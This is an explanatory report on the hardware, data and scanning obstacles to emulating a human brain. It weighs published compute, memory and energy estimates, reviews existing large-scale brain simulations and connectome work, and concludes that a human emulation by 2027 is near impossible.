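Feng and colleagues also recovered much of the lost capacity by bundling spikes. Their software sends spikes through a series of relay points, and those going the same way travel in one large packet. Each relay unpacks the packet, keeps what it needs and repacks the rest. The program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software.

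Their run is a simulation, not an emulation, because the software generated the individual connections at random, within limits set by brain scans. But it shows that a machine made of ordinary processors can route spikes through a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, which the communication barrier was supposed to make impractical.

Dettmers was right that adding chips eventually stops helping. When the team ran a model of half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 gave 93% of the ideal speedup. At 18,432 nodes it was only 71%, because each node had less work to do between messages and spent more time waiting. For a model of the whole brain, though, efficiency was still 94% at 18,432 nodes, so the useful size of a cluster depends on the size of the problem.

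### Delay and energy

The brain's signals travel slowly, which makes delays in a circuit easier to tolerate. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that the typical axon in the corpus callosum is 0.5 to 0.6 µm thick. By a common rule of thumb, an insulated axon carries signals at about 6 metres a second for each micrometre of its thickness, including the insulation. A typical callosal axon would therefore carry signals at around 5 metres a second, and a spike would take about 20 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Light in an optical fibre would travel 4,000 kilometres in that time.

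Inside a data centre, switches add more delay than distance does, but the delay is still small. On LineShine, one hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a message could make 18,000 hops while the spike crossed the brain. An emulation can also reproduce an axon's delay exactly by holding a message back until the right moment.

Feng and colleagues take advantage of this. Each connection in their model has its own delay, with an average of 76 timesteps and a maximum of 354. The software first sends the spikes due immediately, then uses spare capacity to send later ones early, so most of the communication happens while the processors are doing other work. Only connections with very short delays make the machines wait for each other. In a brain, those connections mostly join nearby neurons, which can share a chip.

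Energy use is harder to avoid. If sending a bit from one rack of computers to another takes about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and each neuron spikes once a second, moving every spike across the machine once would use 32 watts. That is already more than a whole brain uses, though it is trivial for a data centre.

The last stage of delivering a spike could take much more energy. In the worst case, all 7,000 of a neuron's targets are on different chips, and each needs its own copy of the spike. If sending each copy took as much energy as sending the original, this would require about 220 kilowatts at 1 spike a second, or 2.2 megawatts at 10. Engineers would not choose such a layout. Hammerstrom, in *The Connectivity Analysis of Simple Association*, observed that real neural networks keep many of their connections local, and Rosen and Halgren's estimates support this. By putting neighbouring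 neurons on the same chip, engineers could deliver most copies without using the long links. Each copy would still have to change the state of a neuron in memory, which takes energy and time on a chip of any shape.

Some people want emulations that think much faster than we do, which would make all of this harder. At 1,000 times the brain's pace, the 20 milliseconds a spike takes to cross the brain would shrink to 20 microseconds, enough for only 18 hops on LineShine. Traffic would also be 1,000 times as heavy. If neurons average 10 spikes a second at normal speed, the sped-up brain's spikes would come to 4,000 terabytes a second. The chips would have to be close together with very fast links, so a compact three-dimensional machine would have a real advantage if engineers could keep it cool.

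## Do existing computers have the memory, speed and power?

Today's largest computers probably have enough memory and speed to run a simple model of every neuron and synapse in a human brain in real time. They would use at least tens of thousands of times as much power as a brain. If an emulation also has to track the chemistry inside each cell, no existing computer comes close.

### How much arithmetic does a brain do?

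The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does each second. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every mental task a brain can. He assumed the right software already existed, though it may be much harder to get than the hardware.

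He relies most on counting signals. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. In the simplest model, each arrival requires one addition, because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's running total by the strength of the synapse. Allowing up to 100 operations per arrival, to cover learning and more complicated effects, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

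Spikes take energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. One calculation based on the brain's energy use puts the cortex's average at 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. At 1.8 a second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 it would need more than the whole body uses. Many older estimates assumed around 100, which the brain doesn't have the energy for. The 1 spike per second in *The Dimensionality Gap* is probably an overestimate, and 10 looks much too high.

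Carlsmith's other methods give less precise estimates. One takes the computing power needed to do the job of a part of the nervous system that computers can already match, and scales it up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes a billion calculations a second, and extrapolated to 10¹⁴ a second for the brain. But the retina may not be typical of the rest of the nervous system.

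Physics suggests a rough upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing than such limits suggest, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

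The remaining method estimates the brain's computing power from its internal communication. AI Impacts (2015) estimated how many connections the brain's signals follow each second, and converted this to FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a computer. The result is about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratios are similar.

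Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. A single H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but it has far too little memory to hold a brain's synapses.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates for brain emulation in their 2008 roadmap. They gave a separate estimate for each level of biological detail, and Carlsmith and AI Impacts quote some of these figures.

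| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | H100s needed, at 10¹⁵ each |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Electrical activity throughout each neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| States of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ | 1 trillion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

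Part of the gap between these figures and Carlsmith's comes from how often synapses are assumed to update. For a simulation of individual neurons, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per update, and 1,000 updates a second whether or not a spike has arrived. (That multiplies to 10¹⁹, so the published 10¹⁸ seems to be a slip, as Carlsmith noticed.) A program that updated each synapse only when a spike arrived would make about one update a second or fewer, and would need about a thousandth of the arithmetic or less.

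Most of the range comes from ignorance about the brain. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, which spans seven powers of ten. Carlsmith suspects that the attendees weren't representative. His own estimate may be too low for an emulation, because it is for a computer that only has to do what a brain can do.

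In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". In the simpler of their two cases, each neuron is a single point that takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond to simulate. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with a detailed membrane model, which takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per compartment.

Simulating 86 billion neurons requires between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the simple model. The detailed model requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s if each compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond. These figures exclude the synapses, which often require more computation than the neurons.

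They concluded that modelling a human brain would need a large cluster, but nothing beyond the biggest AI systems. Their example was the first Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built from 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and which could in theory do 10²⁰ operations a second. That figure is for circuits designed to multiply large tables of numbers, and those circuits would suit a brain model badly. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA lists a peak of 67 trillion operations a second per H100, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ for the cluster, which is still around 15 times what the detailed neurons would need.

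Neither case includes the lasting changes in synapses through which a brain learns. An emulation built this way might keep the original brain's memories, but it couldn't form new long-term ones. Adding those changes would take more computing power, and nobody knows how much more.

### Is memory fast enough?

Moving data usually slows a brain simulation down more than arithmetic does. In the time an H100 takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, it can do about 300 16-bit operations. When a spike reaches a synapse, the chip has to move several bytes to do one or two operations, so more than 99.9% of its arithmetic capacity would be idle. Much less capacity is wasted when the chip runs a language model, because it can fetch a number once and use it for many people's requests together.

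Mishra's serialisation barrier, in *The Dimensionality Gap*, concerns the memory bandwidth needed to emulate a brain. He multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1 spike a second, 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes per update, and gets 4.8 petabytes (4.8 million billion bytes) a second. An H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so by his calculation emulating a brain would take about 1,400 times the bandwidth of one H100.

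Mishra's multiplication is right, but he treats the result as a shortfall that better chips must make up. His 20 to 30 years is the wait for a single GPU that could run the emulation, and only if neurons fire 0.1 times a second. Each GPU has its own memory, so 1,400 H100s together already have the bandwidth he says the emulation needs.

Mishra's inputs could be too high or too low. About 240 H100s would be enough if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, which is his other figure. He allows four bytes for each synapse's strength, although Carlsmith guesses that one would do. But the chip also has to look up which neuron each synapse leads to, and Mishra doesn't count this.

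Mishra's stronger point is that a neuron's targets are scattered around the memory. A GPU fetches data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so if it needs only four bytes, it wastes seven-eighths of the transfer. He puts the speed of scattered access at 1–10% of the peak, which would raise the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 H100s.

The size of the penalty depends on how programmers arrange the data. If a neuron has many targets on the same chip, they can store those synapses side by side and fetch them together. This wouldn't help with completely random wiring spread over 10,000 GPUs, because a neuron would have less than one target per GPU on average. But keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip cuts the traffic between chips, and it should reduce this penalty too.

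The data also has to fit in memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at four bytes each takes 400 terabytes, the memory of 5,000 H100s. If each neuron has 7,000 synapses, the total is 2.4 petabytes, or 30,000 H100s. Also storing each synapse's target could double these numbers.

| | An emulation needs | 100,000 H100s have |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, at 4 bytes per synapse | 0.4–2.4 PB | 8 PB |
| Bandwidth, if access is perfectly efficient | 4.8 PB/s | 335 PB/s |
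| Bandwidth, if access is 10% efficient | 48 PB/s | 335 PB/s |
| Bandwidth, if access is 1% efficient | 480 PB/s | 335 PB/s |

A cluster like the first Colossus falls short only in the last row, where it could still run the emulation at about 70% of normal speed. If neurons fire 0.1 times a second, it has seven times the necessary bandwidth even in that row. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra is about as large and has newer GPUs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American government laboratory, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, at least twice what the larger estimate requires.

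Mishra is right that memory is the scarcer resource. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory. Predictions of brain emulation based on the growth in FLOP/s will therefore tend to be too early.

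### How much power would it take?

Mishra's argument for an energy barrier starts from the claim that an H100 chip uses 60 picojoules per operation, 300 times the brain's 0.2. He gets the 60 by dividing the chip's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations per second, but that division gives 70.

The bigger mistake is the 10¹³ operations a second that Mishra gives as the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion. The chip reaches that speed only when it can skip half the values because they are zero, but without this shortcut the peak is still about 990 trillion, or nearly 10¹⁵. At that speed, the energy per operation is about 0.7 picojoules. Even the lowest speed on the data sheet, for 64-bit numbers, is 34 trillion operations a second, more than three times his figure.

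With the correction, the 10¹⁴ operations a second that Mishra attributes to the brain would take about 70 watts, not his 6 kilowatts. This estimate is close to the brain's 20 watts only because it leaves out nearly all the energy an emulation would use. The chip achieves 0.7 picojoules per operation only when it has a steady supply of data and uses each number many times.

Mishra cites an estimate that fetching eight bytes from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, about 900 times the energy of the arithmetic. Doing this 10¹⁴ times a second takes 64 kilowatts. By coincidence, this is close to the low end of Mishra's range for the whole system, 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts. His ratio of 300 between chip and brain is much too high for the arithmetic alone and about ten times too low for arithmetic and data movement together.

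Mishra gives no calculation for the 6 megawatts, which is 100 times his low figure and the only one in his abstract. But it is plausible, since GPUs use power for much more than fetching data. The 5,000 H100s that could hold 10¹⁴ synapses would draw 3.5 megawatts at full power. With his penalties for scattered access, the GPUs would draw between 10 and 100 megawatts, and the rest of the servers could nearly double that. So his highest figure may be too low.

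Data centres can supply this much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated that xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for its computers in September 2026. That is enough for more than 150 emulations at 6 megawatts each, or several at 100 to 200 megawatts each.

An emulation that used 6 megawatts would need 300,000 times as much power as a brain. The evidence that chips are much less efficient than brains is therefore very strong, even after the corrections above, but it doesn't show that chips can't emulate a brain. Even if silicon needs Mishra's 40 years to match the brain's efficiency, an emulation doesn't have to wait for that if someone will pay for the electricity.

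The inefficiency makes emulation a poor substitute for hiring a person. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 10 megawatts costs $1,000 an hour. Renting the 14,000 H100 GPUs that would draw this power, at $2 an hour each, would cost $28,000 an hour. A government or a large company could afford that for research, but nobody would pay it for ordinary office work.

### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

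Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that physics leaves little room for computers to be vastly more efficient than the brain. He thinks the brain uses at most about ten times as much energy as any machine of its size would need to do the same work with ordinary wiring. If he's right, future chips are unlikely to run an emulation on very little power.

Cannell starts with the wiring, treating a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which needs a minimum amount of energy to pass a bit along without losing it in random noise. By this model, the brain's axons and dendrites need 0.1 to 1 watt. He found that the model also predicts the energy use of real wires on chips quite well.

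Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He compares a synapse to a circuit that multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision by letting electric charges flow. Because the charges move partly at random, it takes about 100,000 of them to get an answer that precise. This brings his combined minimum to 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts he takes the brain to use.

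GPUs are less energy-efficient by comparison because they keep synapse strengths in memory separate from their processors. Cannell estimates that moving every synapse strength in a brain-sized network 3 centimetres, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which he thinks is about 10,000 times as efficient.

Other calculations put the brain much further from the Landauer limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. Mishra gives a ratio of 10² to 10³, but his figure for one synaptic transmission, 1 to 10 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), is 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ times the Landauer limit.

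Cannell can accept numbers like these because he calculates a different minimum. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy for erasing one bit, whereas his minimum assumes that each synapse needs 100,000 charges to do its job. If synapses could do the same job with lower precision, his minimum would be lower. He admits that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, though he thinks the precise ones use most of the energy.

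The main objection to Cannell's limit is that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for sending a signal along a wire. Byrnes, answering a similar argument from a forecaster on Metaculus, points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an axon spends energy along its whole length just to deliver a spike unchanged. Cannell says that light can carry signals over long distances using far less energy, but he considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip. His limit therefore applies to ordinary wires, and a different technology might beat it.

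Even if Cannell is right to doubt that machines can go far beyond the brain's efficiency, his argument doesn't support the hardware claim. He thinks one GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network, and that about 1,000 would have enough memory. Those 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, though each copy would use far more energy than a brain.

### Could AGI need much less than a brain?

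Byrnes thinks AGI needs far less hardware than any of these emulations. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the software efficient.

He starts from Carlsmith's method but chooses lower numbers. Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per spike, he estimates that at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s are needed. He calls even that "very conservative" because good software wouldn't have to imitate neurons. The graphics card he uses as an example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. When he wrote, the median Metaculus forecast of the computing speed needed for AI to match people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his estimate.

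More surprisingly, he guessed that the 100 trillion synapses of an adult brain hold only about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that a model can hold this in roughly a gigabyte. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

Byrnes later raised this guess to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his 75% figure, but the change weakens his example of the RTX 4090, which has only 24 gigabytes of memory, though two H100s could hold 100 gigabytes.

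Cannell objected, in Byrnes's summary, that using memories squeezed into so little space would take more computing. He also found it implausible that a language model stores 100 times as much knowledge about language as an adult, since people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which doesn't require more stored facts. That fits the evidence from office work, where models store a great deal of knowledge but still have trouble learning a particular job. But nobody has measured how much useful information a brain holds, so Byrnes's number is still a guess.

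Someone who wants to emulate a brain can't take this shortcut, because an emulation has to store every detail of the synapses until neuroscientists know which ones matter. It would need thousands of GPUs, while better software could do the same work on two if Byrnes is right.

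## How far has brain emulation got, and what holds it back?

Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but they guessed the connections. They mainly lack data about real brains.

### The largest simulations

In a 2020 paper, Japanese researchers reported simulating a cerebellum about as large as a human's. Their model had 68 billion neurons and ran on the K computer 578 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost ten minutes to simulate.

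*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a whole-brain model that researchers at Fudan University in China ran on 14,012 GPUs. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a run on the LineShine supercomputer with about twice as many synapses.

In 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute simulated a mouse's cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, choosing detail over size by dividing each neuron into many compartments. Dueweke (2025) reports that the model has 86 connected brain regions. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

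| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Each neuron is | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | – | A point | K computer | 578 times slower than real time |
| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | A point | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku | About 32 times slower |
| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | A point | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

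The Fudan model ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second. Quadrupling the firing rate didn't double the running time, which means much of the computation didn't depend on the number of spikes. If the trend holds down to 1 spike a second, the model would still run about 50 times slower than real time. Large clusters seem to have enough memory and bandwidth to do much better, but nobody has reported running a human-scale model in real time.

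A simulation with the right number of neurons but guessed connections is not an emulation. Feng and colleagues used brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks, each with about 870,000 neurons. The scans indicate roughly how strongly two blocks are connected, and the software picks at random which neurons to join. This is like guessing who knows whom in a country from the number of phone calls between its cities. The model also can't learn, because its synapses never change. The researchers left learning out because biologists don't know enough about it to set the rules for a whole brain.

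Random connections also make the memory problem easier, because the software can discard a synapse and regenerate it exactly when needed. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use by 78%. An emulation can't use this method, because a real brain's synapses depend partly on learning, so a random number generator can't reproduce them.

Some reports have made simulations sound larger than they were. Futurism wrote that a team had shown a network the size of the human cortex could run on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* only projects that JUPITER could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The team's largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on a different machine. To estimate the memory needed for bigger networks, the team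 built only four GPUs' share of the network and didn't simulate any activity.

Neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate neurons, are faster but much smaller. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run a full load up to 20 times faster than real time. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from 2025, can hold about 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. Neither machine contains a copy of a brain. They have only about 50 to 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has at least a thousand. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which at up to 2.6 kilowatts each would draw up to about 2 megawatts.

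### Scanning a brain

To emulate a particular brain, researchers would have to preserve and scan it, trace its connections, work out how its neurons and synapses behave, run the model, and compare the result with the living animal.

Preservation is probably the easiest step. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its synapses were clearly visible under an electron microscope. Scanning is much harder, and it destroys the brain. Researchers usually cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and take pictures of every slice.

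The largest pieces of mammal brain mapped in this way are about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one from a mouse's visual cortex. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up 0.2% of the mouse's brain. A piece of human cortex of similar size is about a millionth of a human brain. Imaging a whole human brain at the same resolution would produce at least 2 zettabytes (2 million petabytes) of data.

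*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. Expansion microscopy could be much quicker. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.

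Even so, scanning a human brain in one year would take an estimated 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, according to the memo. The estimate assumes that the fastest existing microscopes can be combined with the best existing way of preparing tissue, which nobody has done at the necessary resolution. The author worked out these rough numbers with a lot of help from Claude, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for anyone to be able to scan a human brain with today's equipment.

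### Tracing the connections

Software follows each neuron from one slice to the next, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two into one. People have to find and fix these mistakes. In the piece of human cortex, they had fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, according to the memo. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by about 150 million people.

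Schons led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects AI to take over nearly all of this work in the next few years. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, already cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. Even then, a human brain would need almost 2 million people working for a year, so the software has to get much better.

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. The first, of the worm *C. elegans*, took about 15 years and appeared in 1986. Researchers have since mapped several more worms. The most complex animal they have mapped completely is the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), correcting the first version of the fly's map took 33 person-years. A newer map, of a male fly, also includes the nerve cord that connects the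 brain to the body.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for small animals today. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to one cent per neuron to map a human connectome for a billion dollars.

### What does a connectome leave out?

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. It doesn't directly show how strong those synapses are, how long a signal takes to cross them, or how much input makes each neuron fire. Mineault calls the connectome a partial but important set of constraints on a simulation.

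The wiring can even be a poor guide to where signals go. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate individual worm neurons and watched how others responded. Across the more than 23,000 pairs of neurons tested, signals often didn't flow as predicted from the connectome. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

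Recordings of a living brain could fill in some of the missing values, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. In the worm, the most recorded at once is about half. In mice, it is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and the method is too slow to catch every spike. Human recordings cover only tiny areas, usually in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons.

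Researchers can sometimes infer the missing values by training a model. Machine Learning for Science (2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system that takes its wiring from the connectome and has 735 unknown parameters. The researchers started with guesses for these values and trained the model to detect motion. The trained model accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

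This is the best reason to think an emulation won't require measuring every synapse. But the method may not work nearly as well for people. Fly brains are very similar to one another, and their wiring determines much of what flies do. In mammals, much more depends on learning, so a human emulation would need the values for one particular brain.

An emulation also needs the rules by which synapses change. To learn them, scientists would like to watch the same synapses for days, but the methods that show the finest details destroy the tissue. The memo's author considers these rules the critical uncertainty. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first but gradually become less like the original person, much as someone's personality can change after years of taking a drug.

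### Why is there still no digital worm?

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but no model reproduces everything the worm does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. The project couldn't get much further because scientists had measured only a few of the electrical properties of the worm's cells, and it had to borrow values from other animals. A newer model, BAAIWorm, moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons and can't learn, and a program set its synapse strengths by adjusting them until the activity looked right.

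Another group ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their results suggest that predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Worms are harder to study than their size suggests. They wriggle so much that microscopes lose track of their neurons, and many of those neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Schons argues that failure to emulate the worm therefore doesn't prove that emulating larger brains is hopeless, and he expects zebrafish larvae to be a better test. The larvae are transparent, and researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same animal's brain.

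A shortage of computing power didn't cause the failure. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Models of the fly have done better. In 2024 a team that included Philip Shiu simulated the whole fly brain using its connectome. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly feed, and the model's firing roughly matched recordings from real flies. But most of the simulated brain was silent, and the model couldn't learn or fly.

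In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a simulated fly body moving around a virtual world. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of Eon's claims, attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly body. They trained an extra neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who think a random network might have worked too. If almost any network can make the body walk, walking is not evidence that a brain model is accurate. Shiu conceded that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

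The same problem affects the videos of virtual flies playing computer games that spread online in September 2026. Mineault looked at how people had made them and found that most lacked a working loop from the senses through the brain to the muscles. In one demo, a fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its creator said the fly had learned a single song and couldn't play others.

A good test would compare the model with versions that have scrambled wiring, and check whether silencing a neuron has the same effect in the model as in a living fly. Researchers have not agreed on any such tests for a whole animal, so even a successful emulation might be hard to recognise.

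### Is flat hardware the obstacle?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the summary of the 2025 report, says that the main barrier is data and "is not hardware or algorithms". Its writers want more funding for experiments, so we might expect them to emphasise data, but evidence from worms and flies supports their view. Any gaming PC can run a simple model of either animal, and researchers have both connectomes, yet nobody has emulated either one.

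Mishra thinks hardware is the limit, and the people who build large simulations give him some support. Feng and colleagues' program used only about 1% of LineShine's peak arithmetic speed, mostly because it was waiting for data. Schons says the Fudan model ran so slowly mainly because of communication between GPUs, and that memory is the main computational bottleneck for large brains.

Placing more memory directly on top of processors would help with this, so the third dimension is useful. But slow memory only makes an emulation slower or more expensive. If the Fudan team had the correct wiring and synapse strengths for a human brain, and enough memory to store them, they could start running a simple model of it on flat chips at about a hundredth of normal speed. Without that data, they would have to guess the connections even on a perfect three-dimensional computer.

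Hardware may become the main obstacle later, if better data show that an emulation has to track the chemistry inside every cell.

### When might a human emulation arrive?

The leaders of earlier projects were far too optimistic. Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, said in 2009 that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's later Human Brain Project had related goals and a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Both projects produced useful tools and data, but neither produced an emulation of a rodent or human brain.

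Schons gives more cautious estimates. The later ones depend on success with a small brain first.

| Emulation | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva | In 3–8 years | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His figure of tens of billions also depends on scanning getting cheaper, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. He expects the first emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't have any one person's memories or personality.

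Newer projects have similar timescales. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported that Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The article notes doubts about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be.

Very capable AI could speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it would still have to wait for tissue to absorb chemicals and for laboratory-grown neurons to mature. The memo's author thinks that if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulating a human brain would realistically take over a year, or about six months if everything went right the first time. If AGI had to build the emulation, the emulation couldn't be a requirement for AGI.

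The chance of a human brain emulation by December 2027 is therefore close to zero. Researchers haven't finished emulating a fly brain, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and most of the microscopes needed to scan a human brain don't exist. Putting a three-dimensional chip on sale tomorrow would bring human brain emulation almost no closer.
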